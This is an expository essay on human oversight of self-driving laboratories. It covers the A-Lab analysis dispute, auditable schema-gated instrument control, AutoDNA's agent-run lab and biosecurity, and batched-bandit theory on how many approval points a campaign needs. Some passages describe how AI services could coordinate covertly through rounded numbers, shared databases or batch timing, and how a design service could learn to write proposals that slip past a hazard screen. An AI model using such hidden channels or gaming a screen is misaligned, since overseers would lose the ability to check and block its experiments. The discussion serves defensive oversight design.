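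The three recipes show the conflict in numbers. Suppose that A's yield is exactly 10 and that one run of B would reveal B's true yield. B's expected yield is 9, so running it yields 1 unit less than A on average in this round. Afterwards the campaign can use whichever recipe is better, which adds an average of about 1.15 units to every later round. In the last round, A is the right choice because no later round can use the information. With one more round to come, running B is slightly better on average, and with nine more its expected advantage is about 9 units. The right choice depends on how uncertain B's yield is and how many rounds are left, and the estimate of 9 doesn't include either.

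The separation principle can fail even for linear systems with Gaussian noise, if two controllers cannot share what they know. Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist, proved this in 1968 with a small counterexample. One controller sees a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and, in a standard version, standard deviation 5. It may shift the number, at a cost of 0.04 times the square of the shift. A second controller sees the shifted number through noise with standard deviation 1 and has to guess it, at a cost equal to the square of its error. The total cost depends on what passes between them:

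- If the first controller can tell the second the number, it leaves the number alone and the cost is zero.
- If it cannot, and both controllers follow straight-line rules, the average cost is at least 0.96.
- If the first controller instead moves every positive number to +5 and every negative one to −5, the second can nearly always tell which it was, and the average cost falls to about 0.40.

In the last case the shifted number is the message. So passing less information between services does not stop them from coordinating if they share an objective, and it creates pressure during training to find another channel. A design service might learn to round its magnesium levels to a few recognisable values, from which a later service could tell why it had chosen a recipe. The loan model that conveyed nationality through the tone of a summary had learned something very similar.

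### A fuller handoff makes one system

Each addition to the handoff restores some performance and makes the split loop more like a unified optimizer. If the services pass only bare estimates, they stay with A when B is the better bet, so someone who modelled them as one competent agent pursuing yield would predict the wrong experiment. With the full belief state and a rule that uses it well, they run the same experiments as a unified optimizer, and the one-agent model fits by the test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose.

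A laboratory therefore cannot have a handoff that both loses nothing and keeps the loop from being an agent, but it can decide how much performance to give up. If the robots can test every candidate anyway, passing little information between the services lowers performance only slightly. In a search through four million recipes, it could remove most of the benefit of closing the loop.

A shared database can unintentionally merge the services. The A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders, keeps a record of which pairs of solids react and what they form. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the laboratory collected 88 such reactions in 17 days and consulted them in all its other experiments, including those aimed at different materials. When a new set of ingredients forms the same intermediates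 as a set that failed, the laboratory skips the hotter runs. This can rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes for a material.

Services that keep no memory of their own can still share a memory through common storage, so a limit on memory has to cover what a service can write there as well as what it retains. Fixed columns for ingredients, temperatures and products are safer than free-text notes because they leave much less room for instructions, although Witsenhausen's example shows that even a number can be used to send a message.

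### The A-Lab dispute

The data handed from one service to the next can also be complete but wrong. In the A-Lab, people supplied a list of target materials predicted by calculation to be stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks that depends on how a crystal's atoms are arranged.

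An ensemble of 100 variants of a neural network then identified the compounds in each pattern, with the share that agreed taken as the confidence. A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a calculated pattern until it matches the measured one. The estimated proportions of the compounds went to the laboratory's server. If the target made up more than half the sample, the search ended. Otherwise an algorithm chose another recipe.

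The analysis supplied both the data that the loop learned from and the test of whether the loop had succeeded. If the software mistakes another compound for the target, the loop records a success and moves on to other targets, so the robots collect no further data that might reveal the mistake. The loop may also add a false reaction to the database that guides other searches.

The paper first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, with a claim of 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. A review article, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, repeats these figures.

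Chemists at Princeton and University College London challenged the result within months, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in a disordered form, in which different elements share positions in the crystal at random instead of each having its own. The A-Lab's targets came from a database of calculations that represents every compound as ordered, so a known disordered material could be mistaken for a new ordered one.

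In January 2026 the A-Lab's researchers published a correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*, 2026). They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now says "inorganic" instead of "novel".

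The correction is compatible with most of what Leeman and colleagues found, because the two groups counted different things. The corrected paper counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success. By that standard, the A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets, a good result for a robot trying each for the first time. This count shows little about how many of the 36 were discoveries, and the corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

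The A-Lab already had separate programs for identifying compounds, checking the fit and choosing recipes, so dividing the software was not enough to catch the errors. Whether an independent analysis service would have caught them depends on the error.

| Error in the original account | What might have caught it |
|---|---|
| Four compounds whose patterns other known compounds could also explain | An analysis that had to consider those alternatives, followed by a different kind of measurement |
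| One compound that was in the training data | A comparison of the targets with the training data before the campaign |
| "Novel" materials that earlier researchers had reported | A search of the literature by someone who knew the chemistry |

Only the first of these is a job for the analysis service. A second copy of the same software would have been little help, because 100 network variants trained on the same simulated patterns can all make the same mistake. The laboratory did call in people when the automated refinement fitted poorly, but that does not catch a wrong compound that fits well.

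The analysis by hand addressed a different question, which was whether any known compound could explain the peaks and how its fit compared with the target's. An independent service with this task could have marked the four doubtful results as inconclusive while the robots were still running. It could not have settled them, since the researchers judged X-ray diffraction alone insufficient. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry in future. The analysis step is therefore independent when it uses different evidence or addresses a different question, and a laboratory can do either without giving the analysis to another company.

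An opinion piece in Chemistry World reports that one of the A-Lab's researchers accepted that people would have done the analysis better than the software. But the analysis influenced the choice of experiments less than the A-Lab's design suggests. Thirty of the 36 confirmed materials came from recipes proposed by the literature-trained models, and the learning algorithm improved the yield for only nine targets. For most materials, a mistake in the analysis would have affected the reported score more than it affected the choice of experiments.

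### Typed requests, refusals and records

People could redo the A-Lab's analysis because the laboratory had kept the diffraction patterns. That kind of access is a reason to have boundaries between services even if the loop as a whole is an agent. At each boundary, people can inspect a message, block it or keep a copy.

One way to build such a boundary is to accept only typed requests, which have named fields with a permitted kind of value in each. The formal description of the fields is a schema, and a workflow is schema-gated if nothing runs until a program has checked it against the schema. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a design of this kind in which every call to an instrument has five parts:

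$$c_i = \langle r_i,\ o_i,\ \theta_i,\ \delta_i,\ \kappa_i \rangle$$

The role $r_i$ names a capability, such as "heater". The operation $o_i$ is to set, execute or read something, so a service cannot send a goal such as "improve the yield" in this format. The parameters $\theta_i$ give values with units, such as a temperature and a holding time. The waiting policy $\delta_i$ covers time limits, retries and what counts as finished, and the key $\kappa_i$ keeps the instrument from carrying out the same request twice.

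Before a call reaches an instrument, software checks its units, ranges and preconditions, and whether the equipment is free. A range check would have rejected the negative volumes of water that GPT-5 specified at Ginkgo. Like the checks in the Toronto dye laboratory, it would not have shown whether the experiment was wise.

A second set of checks would run during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues combine three safety margins into one number:

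$$m_t = \min\left\{\frac{T_{\text{crit}}-T_t}{s_T},\ \frac{F_{\max}-\|F_t\|}{s_F},\ \frac{d_t-d_{\text{safe}}}{s_d}\right\}$$

The margins are for temperature $T$, the robot's contact force $F$ and its distance $d$ from glassware, and the scales $s$ make them comparable. If the margins are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, then $m_t$ is 0.1, because a safe temperature does not offset the risk that the arm will knock over a vial. If the lowest value in the monitoring window is below a preset threshold, or the sensor data are stale, the system blocks pending actions and moves to a safe state. Irreversible operations are marked so that the software can require a higher level of approval or forbid automatic retries.

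The proposed record links each proposal to the decision about it, the command sent to the device and the device's reply. An investigator could then distinguish between a bad proposal, a blocked proposal and a device failure. The system would send a command only after logging its proposal and approval.

Most of this is still a plan. Zhang and colleagues have built a control engine, connections to devices and a store of commands and responses, but they have yet to train the model that would propose actions or test the safety system as a whole. They sensibly propose to test it by deliberately introducing faults, since a record with no accidents means little if nothing ever challenged the gate. They would count how many hazardous actions the gate stops and how many normal ones it stops by mistake, and measure how long the laboratory takes to reach a safe state.

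In their design, the model that proposes actions receives a window of recent confirmed events as context, and those events come from the same record that auditors would read. The audit trail therefore also serves as the loop's memory, which shows how easily a safeguard can become part of the agent. An engineer could keep two copies of the record and give the services access only to the fields they need, but the model would then plan somewhat less well.

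Much of this checking is possible without splitting the loop. A unified optimizer also has to send instructions to robots, and a laboratory can check them first, as Smith and colleagues did with the program that rejected GPT-5's unworkable plates. Splitting the loop also lets people see the messages before that point. They can compare the analysis with the raw measurements, or see which candidates the design service offered and which ones the selection step did not choose. In a unified optimizer, much of this information may exist only in internal calculations or in whatever notes the model wrote.

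A valid, properly logged request can still produce bad data. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups, gradual drift and silent failures among the hazards of automated biology. A schema check can confirm that a robot received the right instruction for well B7, but detecting that someone loaded the wrong tube requires a control sample or a second measurement.

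### AutoDNA and the screening of hazards

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has many of these boundaries and no regular human selection. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. In its largest demonstration, the laboratory used 11,382 hardware operations to write digital data into DNA, store it and read it back correctly.

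An earlier paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes six agents built on language models. One plans experiments. Three others help it by searching the literature, tracking reagents and suggesting improvements. The fifth turns the plan into code, and the sixth schedules the instruments, runs the code and validates the results. The planner then decides whether to try again.

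The agents operate the instruments through what Wu and colleagues call atomic services. A thermal cycler, for example, has one service to set a temperature and another to start. The coding agent wrote working commands when it was given descriptions of these services, but only vague pseudocode without them. It also used the instrument descriptions to find and add a missing transfer step, without which the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

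In one campaign, a user asked for a way to build DNA strands with enzymes, with yield as the first priority and speed as the second. The agents compared two washing buffers, added a surfactant, and raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt, the enzyme and the building blocks. The yield per step rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. They then tried a shorter reaction, got a yield of 97.8%, and stopped.

This is an ordinary closed loop divided among specialist agents, but it differs from the proposed split in three ways. The planner both designs the experiments and decides whether to continue. The agent that runs an experiment also validates its result, so execution and analysis are not independent. And the agents define the search space themselves, which Wu and colleagues present as an advantage because it may turn up options that experts would overlook. In the messenger RNA campaign, by contrast, only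 people could raise the limits on an ingredient. The agents also communicate in ordinary language, so they can pass on hypotheses as well as numbers. People can read these messages, but a schema can check little of their content.

People still did much of the work. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). The demonstrations used only nucleic acids, not cells or animals. Turner adds that the study does not show novices could use such a system for dangerous work.

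The concern is who watches the system while it runs. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who told *Nature*'s news service that people set up the operation and "then you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments. Chen thereby concedes much of the point, because these measures would put people back at some of the steps that the agents now take alone.

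James Zou writes in a commentary that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity," a distinction that applies to every check described so far. AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation before running it. This can catch an attempt to measure a sample that is not yet in the machine, but a harmful experiment can consist entirely of valid commands. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* divides the risks into biosafety, which concerns accidents and errors, and biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse. A temperature limit helps with biosafety but does almost nothing for biosecurity. Zhang and colleagues leave biological hazards to separate controls and human approval.

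Zou would screen proposed experiments before anyone runs them. Turner would add controls on who can use the laboratory, records of who authorised the work, and tests of whether the screening detects prohibited experiments when agents can act as well as write text.

Splitting the loop makes screening harder in one respect, because a service that receives only part of a campaign may miss a hazard that is visible in the whole. Whoever does the screening therefore needs to see the entire campaign.

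That requirement conflicts with the limits on the other services. A design service is easier to keep bounded if it knows little about the campaign, but a screener needs to know the campaign's purpose, history and all planned experiments. A laboratory can reconcile the two by giving the screener all of this information but letting it only refuse an experiment or refer it to a person, not propose a replacement. The laboratory should also keep the reasons for refusals out of the design service's training, because the service could otherwise learn to write proposals that pass the screen.

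## How many decision points a campaign needs in theory

When a person has to approve experiments, the robots wait through every approval, whether the list has one recipe on it or a hundred. A laboratory that pauses for approval will therefore want to cover many experiments with each pause. The campaign then runs in batches, with one decision point before each batch. (A fixed rule decides almost instantly, so it creates no such pressure.)

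Clinical trials already treat patients in batches, because doctors cannot wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016, *Batched Bandit Problems*). The phases that the US Food and Drug Administration requires before it approves a drug are also batches.

The drawback is that results arrive only at the end of a batch. As Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, running experiments in parallel gathers more information in less time, but no experiment can benefit from the others in its batch. If the first well on a plate shows that a magnesium-rich mixture fails, the robots still run the other magnesium-rich wells. *tidyHEBO* (2026) measured the loss on a set of benchmark tasks. Compared with choosing one experiment at a time, the optimizer's median score was 9% worse with batches of up to two,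 10% with up to four, 25% with up to eight and 34% with up to 16.

### Regret, with two recipes

Theorists measure this loss as regret, the total shortfall compared with always running the best experiment. Suppose one recipe yields 10 on average and another yields 9, and the laboratory can run 100 experiments. Each run of the worse recipe adds 1 to the regret. If people must choose all 100 in advance, they can only guess which recipe is better, and splitting the runs evenly gives a regret of 50.

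One decision point in the middle helps a lot. The laboratory first runs both recipes equally often, then gives all the remaining experiments to whichever had the higher average. If single measurements scatter around the true yield with a standard deviation of 2, the size of the first batch has this effect:

| Experiments in the first batch | Regret in the first batch | Chance of then picking the worse recipe | Expected total regret |
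|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 32 |
| 20 | 10 | 13% | 21 |
| 60 | 30 | 3% | 31 |

A short first batch leads to bad decisions, and a long one wastes experiments on the worse recipe. The second batch contains no exploration because it is the last and, as Perchet and colleagues observe, there is no later batch in which to use its results.

Regret suits a clinical trial, where every experiment affects a patient, better than a protein campaign, where a mediocre recipe wastes only reagents. If only the final recipe matters, the better measure is simple regret, the shortfall of the recipe the campaign recommends at the end. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021) analyses a method for smooth functions that always picks the recipe with the most uncertain yield. The method's list of experiments does not depend on the results, so people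 could approve the whole list on the first day, yet its simple regret shrinks at the best possible rate in the worst case. By that standard, a campaign needs no decisions along the way. But real problems are often easier than the worst case, and adaptive choices can then help a lot, as they did in the perovskite laboratory.

### A finite list of options

For a list of $K$ separate options and $T$ experiments, the best worst-case regret with a decision after every experiment grows as $\sqrt{KT}$. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, worked out what happens with only $B$ batches. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret becomes

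$$\sqrt{K}\;T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-B})}$$

| Batches | Power of $T$ | Value for $T$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 464 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 193 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 136 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 116 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 100 |

Each extra batch removes more than half of the remaining excess in the power, so about $\log\log T$ batches are enough. Gao and colleagues prove that no method can use fewer, up to a constant factor. Taking the logarithm twice makes a large number small. In base 2, 10,000 becomes 13.3 and then 3.7.

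In the worst case, the options are so alike that telling them apart takes much of the campaign. When one option is clearly better, a method that decides after every experiment has far lower regret, and matching it takes more batches. The algorithm that Esfandiari and colleagues propose sets $q = T^{1/B}$ and runs every surviving option about $q^i$ times in batch $i$. After each batch it drops the options that are clearly worse, and it spends the last batch on the apparent best. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best one, the expected regret is at most

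$$9\,T^{1/B}\,\ln(2KTB)\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

With 10,000 experiments and four batches, $q$ is 10, so a surviving recipe gets 10 runs, then 100, then 1,000. The factor $T^{1/B}$ comes from this growth. There may be enough evidence to drop a bad recipe just after a batch begins, but the robots keep running it until the batch ends, and by then it has had roughly ten times as many runs as were needed to reject it. The factor is 100 with two batches, 10 with four and about 3 with eight. It stops mattering once the number of batches is of order $\log T$, and Gao and colleagues show that nearly that many are necessary.

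These results assume that everything learned in one batch is available for the next, which the limits on a bounded service may prevent. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that near-optimal worst-case regret over $K$ options takes at least on the order of $K/W$ batches if only $W$ bits pass from batch to batch. A campaign that compares 1,000 recipes but can pass on summaries of only ten would therefore need something like 100 decision points, however the services use the record. A shared database counts as memory, so a laboratory that restricts it to keep the loop from becoming an agent will need its people to make decisions more often.

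### Batched pure exploration

Treating every recipe as a separate option won't work when robots can test only a thousand of four million recipes. The search is possible if yield is smooth, meaning that similar recipes give similar yields. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches* (Li and Scarlett, 2021) uses this smoothness in an algorithm called batched pure exploration.

Their surrogate model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the yield of a recipe $x$ from the yields of similar recipes. A formula called the kernel, $k$, defines how similar two recipes are. The model's uncertainty about $x$, written $u$, follows from

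$$u^2 = k(x,x) - c^{\top}(M+\lambda I)^{-1}c$$

The first term is the squared uncertainty before any experiment, and the second is the reduction from the experiments so far. The list $c$ holds the similarity of $x$ to each recipe already run, the table $M$ holds the similarities of those recipes to one another, and $\lambda I$ allows for measurement noise. The formula contains no measured yields, so the software can calculate how much a whole batch will reduce the uncertainty before the robots run any of it.

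The algorithm has six steps:

1. Treat every recipe as a candidate.
2. Set the size of the next batch to $N_i = \lceil\sqrt{T N_{i-1}}\,\rceil$, rounding up and starting from $N_0 = 1$.
3. Add the most uncertain candidate to the batch, update the uncertainties as if the robots had already run it, and repeat until the batch is full.
4. Run the whole batch and fit the model to the results of that batch alone.
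5. Give each candidate an upper and a lower bound, by adding a multiple of its uncertainty to its predicted yield and subtracting the same amount.
6. Drop every candidate whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound, then return to step 2 until the campaign has used all $T$ experiments.

Recipes A, B and C from the earlier example, with predicted yields of 10 ± 1, 9 ± 4 and 6 ± 2, show how step 6 works. With a multiple of one, their lower bounds are 9, 5 and 4 and their upper bounds are 11, 13 and 8. C's upper bound is below A's lower bound, so the algorithm drops C and keeps the other two.

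Step 4 ignores all earlier batches when it fits the model. Li and Scarlett do this because their proof relies on a tight error bound that holds only if the experiments being analysed were chosen without using any of their measured yields. In their simulations, a version that kept all the data reached similar regret.

For a campaign of 10,000 experiments, the batch sizes are 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and a final 112. The laboratory chooses the first batch before it has any results, so only four of the five decisions use data. The sizes spread the regret evenly over the large batches. After a batch of $N_{i-1}$ experiments, no surviving candidate falls short of the best by more than about $1/\sqrt{N_{i-1}}$, leaving out a factor for how hard the function is to learn. The next batch, of $N_i$ experiments, therefore adds at most about $N_i/\sqrt{N_{i-1}}$ to the regret. This bound is about 100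 for each of the second (1,000/√100), third (3,163/√1,000) and fourth (5,625/√3,163) batches.

Li and Scarlett prove that, for $T$ experiments, the algorithm never needs more than $\lceil\log_2\log_2 T\rceil + 1$ batches. The limit is five batches for 36,000 experiments, OpenAI's count for its protein campaign with Ginkgo, and six for four billion. For the 1,017 recipes of the 2020 protein campaign, the algorithm would use four batches, of 32, 181, 430 and 374, whereas Borkowski and colleagues used ten rounds.

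### Setting the review dates in advance

Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, generalise the batch sizes to $\lceil T^{1-a^i}\rceil$, where $a = 1/2$ gives the original rule. They also remove a factor of $B$ from the regret bound by choosing sizes that make the last batch's regret outweigh the rest. For rougher functions $a$ can be smaller, so these harder problems need fewer batches, because a small batch reveals too little about a rough function to be worth stopping to analyse.

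A few decision points can be nearly optimal largely because even the best achievable result is poor. For a yield that depends on 11 ingredients and has a smoothness of 1.5 on the scale they use, their formulas imply that three batches are enough to be nearly optimal over 10,000 experiments. But even with a decision after every experiment, the worst-case regret grows with the number of experiments $T$ as $T^{0.89}$. That is about 3,700 if the constants are ignored, while a campaign that learned nothing would have a regret of 10,000.

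Ma and colleagues prove that letting batch sizes depend on earlier results can improve the worst-case regret by at most a small power of the number of batches, which they regard as negligible. People can therefore write the review points into the campaign limits before the first experiment with essentially no loss in worst-case regret. Fixed sizes also prevent services from passing information to each other through the timing of batches. According to *Memory--Batch Tradeoffs in Lipschitz Bandits* (2026), when a learner has very little memory, the moment it ends a batch can itself carry information to the next one.

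Fixed batch sizes need not be equal. Li and Scarlett found that equal batches did much worse in their simulations, especially when there were few batches. Five equal batches of 2,000 would commit a fifth of the campaign before anyone had seen a result. Choosing the sizes well can matter more than adding a batch. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 experiments, three batches gave a regret of 464 with one setting of $a$ and 678 with another, while four batches under the original rule gave 506.

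Reviewers' schedules may not allow the ideal batch sizes. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, study batches whose ends are set externally, such as by irregular review dates. For a finite list of options, their worst-case guarantee weakens with the square root of the largest ratio between a batch's size and the number of experiments before it (for the first batch, they use its size as the ratio). If the only reviewer goes on holiday after 200 experiments and the robots run 2,000 more in the meantime, the ratio is 10. If that is the largest ratio in the campaign, the guarantee is about three times weaker. The same holiday after 4,000 experiments would do almost no harm, so it matters most that reviewers are available early in a campaign.

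### Where the theory stops

All these results describe how regret grows as campaigns get longer, and the constants they leave out can be large. For two options with a gap of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a campaign of 10,000 experiments and four batches, the bound from Esfandiari and colleagues is about 10,800. Running the worse option every time would give a regret of only 1,000, so the bound is correct but useless in this case. In simulations of 1,000 experiments, Li and Scarlett found that a standard method with a decision after every experiment had lower regret than any of their batched versions, as one would expect.

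The theory of batched pure exploration also assumes that the laboratory knows what kind of smoothness the function has and how strongly it can vary. For a new chemical system, the laboratory has no such information. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, study a related problem in which the best of two options depends on circumstances. They note that no method can fully adapt to an unknown smoothness, even with unlimited decisions. They also show that with few batches, not knowing how clearly the two options differ worsens performance, although this effect nearly disappears once the number of batches passes the order of $\log\log T$. *Dimension-Adaptive Batched Lipschitz Narrowing Without Knowing the Zooming Dimension* (2026) partly addresses the problem with a method that reaches the best growth rate in about $\log\log T$ batches without knowing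 how much of the search space is nearly as good as the best point. The method still assumes that the function cannot change too abruptly.

The $\log\log T$ results also assume that yields stay the same throughout the campaign. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that if yields can change arbitrarily, regret is at least of order $T/B$, which is 2,000 for 10,000 experiments in five batches. A gradual drift in the lysate would do less damage, but it is a reason to check more often than the $\log\log T$ results suggest.

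Another assumption is ample parallel capacity. The fourth batch of 5,625 recipes would fill 56 of the 102-recipe plates from the 2020 campaign. A laboratory that runs one plate at a time and checks the results after each has a fixed batch size. For that case, Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove that regret rises only by a constant factor compared with choosing one experiment at a time. Li and Scarlett note that this result relies on an initial stage of experiments that the bound does not count. With fixed-size batches, the number of decisions also grows in proportion to the length of the campaign.

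Finally, the theory covers only a search for the best point in a fixed space with a fixed measure of success. The researchers who raised the limit on NTPs in the messenger RNA campaign changed the space, and a chemist who decides to study an unexpected product instead changes the goal. We can't use the theory to calculate how many such decisions a project needs. A laboratory doing open-ended research should therefore expect to need four or five reviews to search one space well, and others to decide whether it is still the right space.

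### One sample at a time

In this theory, a batch is a set of experiments that somebody chose from the same information, and the robots need not run them simultaneously. An instrument that handles one sample at a time can work through an approved queue, so a person can still make only a few decisions. If each experiment takes time $s$ and each approval takes time $w$, the campaign lasts

$$Ts + Bw$$

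Measuring 100 samples at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. If every approval takes an hour, approving each sample separately brings the total to 125 hours. Batched pure exploration would divide the samples into batches of 10, 32, 57 and 1, for a total of 29 hours.

However, splitting the loop is a bigger disadvantage on this instrument, which runs one sample at a time, than on one that runs whole plates. When 102 results arrive together, even a unified optimizer has to choose 102 recipes at once, so a person who decides once per plate has just as much information. Here, a unified optimizer can use every result before it chooses the next sample, without losing machine time. The split loop has to either wait for approval after each sample or run samples that the latest results would have ruled out.

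The instrument can keep running during a review if the queue still holds approved samples, but the person then decides on slightly old results. *Delayed Feedback in Kernel Bandits* (2023) adapts batched pure exploration to results that arrive late, and proves that the extra regret depends only on the average delay. An hour's review on this instrument is a delay of about four samples. That would matter in a campaign of 20 samples but much less in one of 1,000, because the extra regret does not grow with the length of the campaign.

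## How much time the split costs in practice

A day of waiting for approval hardly matters if each experiment takes a week, but half an hour of waiting can triple the length of a campaign whose experiments take minutes. If the robots stand idle during every decision, then

$$\text{campaign time} = \text{rounds} \times (\text{laboratory time} + \text{decision time})$$

A unified optimizer's decision time is close to zero.

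| Campaign | Laboratory time per round | Decision time per round | Unified optimizer | Split loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weekly rounds | 7 days | 1 day | 70 days | 80 days |
| Twenty single measurements | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 15 hours |

The first campaign becomes 14% longer and the second three times as long. The slowdown depends only on the ratio of decision time to laboratory time, not on the number of rounds. The 15-minute measurement time matches that of the instrument Liu and colleagues used. The delays occur only when a person, rather than a fixed rule, makes the selection.

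### Most of the delay is waiting

A proposal may take only ten minutes to read, but it can wait for hours until somebody notices it. Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *By how much can closed loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, modelled this delay for a researcher who looks after simulations on a shared computer. A job that finishes during weekday office hours waits one hour on average. The average wait is three hours for a job that finishes in the evening, five for one that finishes overnight and 24 for one that finishes at the weekend. If jobs are equally likely to finish at any hour of the week, the overall average is about nine hours.

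Weekends account for three quarters of the average wait for an approval. Covering them like weekdays would reduce the average to just over three hours, and staffing every hour like office hours would reduce it to one. Ten approvals would then add ten hours to a campaign instead of nearly four days. The waits in the model are assumptions about working habits, not measurements, but they suggest that much of the delay comes from staffing.

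Kavalsky and colleagues worked out how much each component of a closed loop contributes to its speed. Their loop searched for catalysts entirely by simulation. They timed a researcher doing the routine steps by hand and software doing the same steps.

| Component | Conventional approach | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model of the bare surface | 16 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Simulating a molecule on that surface | 46 hours | 20 hours, with better starting guesses |
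| Waiting for someone to restart or repair a job | 9 hours | None |
| Finding all 33 good catalysts in a set of about 300 | Random search | About three times as fast |

Together these changes made the search about ten times as fast. Replacing most of the simulations with a model trained on earlier ones raised the estimated speedup to between 15 and 20 times.

A split loop could keep nearly all of this gain. Automation removed the waits for someone to repair and resubmit jobs, which an execution service can do without a person. A person would only need to approve the next catalyst, and each catalyst requires about 200 simulations. If a large computer runs all 200 at once, a catalyst takes about 39 hours, so a nine-hour wait for approval adds 24%. If the simulations run one after another, a catalyst takes more than five months and the same wait adds 0.2%.

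Waiting also wastes less time if the robots have other work. With 15-minute measurements and 30-minute waits, a laboratory could run three lines of investigation on one instrument, measuring a sample from one line while the other two wait for approval. Twenty measurements would then take about five and a half hours instead of 15, but each proposal would be made without the two results still pending. This works only if the half-hour is mostly waiting. If a chemist needs 30 minutes of concentrated work for each decision, 20 decisions take ten hours however the laboratory schedules them.

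Some closed loops already run asynchronously. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on self-driving laboratories, cites a search for organic laser materials that Strieth-Kalthoff, Hao and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. The search, described in their title as "delocalized" and "asynchronous", ran across several laboratories that did not have to keep pace with one another. In such an arrangement, one laboratory can keep making molecules while another waits for approval.

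### What acceleration factors measure

Published speed-ups of self-driving laboratories are usually given as an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested method needs. Because the factor compares numbers of experiments, it doesn't measure how much time splitting the loop adds. In the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, the factor ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

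But these factors mostly show how much better an algorithm is than chance. Of the 33 comparisons that Adesiji and colleagues list, 19 test an algorithm against random search and six against a grid or Latin hypercube. Another six compare two algorithms or two versions of one. Only two involve people, and none compares a loop that waits for approval with one that does not.

If a person approves everything the algorithm proposes, the experiments and the acceleration factor stay the same, but waiting for approval can make the work take longer. Suppose random search needs 60 experiments to reach a target and an algorithm needs 10, an acceleration factor of six. If the laboratory runs one experiment a day, a random list approved in advance takes 60 days and a unified optimizer takes 10. A split loop that also waits a day for each approval takes 20 days, which is still three times as fast as the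 random list.

For experiments run one at a time, the split loop beats that list as long as

$$\frac{\text{decision time}}{\text{laboratory time}} < \text{acceleration factor} - 1$$

A laboratory with 15-minute measurements could wait up to 75 minutes for each approval at the median factor of 6 before working through a random list became just as fast, but only four and a half minutes at a factor of 1.3. The case for closing the loop is weak in a search with such a low factor, and waiting for a person to approve each selection can easily cancel the whole gain.

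The advantage also changes during a campaign. Adesiji and colleagues compared the best result so far with the best that random search would have found in the same number of experiments. The ratio typically peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable variable, then declined as random search caught up. For a protein recipe with 11 ingredients, that would be 110 to 220 experiments, or roughly the first two plates of the 2020 campaign. This pattern favours small, frequent rounds early and larger batches later, as does the theory of batched experiments.

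### People who choose and people who approve

A chemist who overrules the algorithm can delay a campaign more than one who takes a day to approve its choice. In one study that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists and an optimizer were each given the task of raising the yield of the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimizer had overtaken their average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions available, which none of the chemists found.

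The other study simulated a search for the best temperature at which to make a material. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and a well-tuned algorithm needed ten. If each trial took a week, the experts would finish in 91 to 98 days. The algorithm would finish in 80 days even if someone took a day to approve each proposal.

The people in these studies worked without the algorithm's suggestions, so a chemist who picks from a good shortlist should lose less. The chemists also had an early lead. They started with knowledge of similar reactions, while an optimizer of this kind usually has to learn from the campaign's own data. A laboratory could use that lead by letting a chemist choose the first experiments, then switching to a fixed rule after the first few results.

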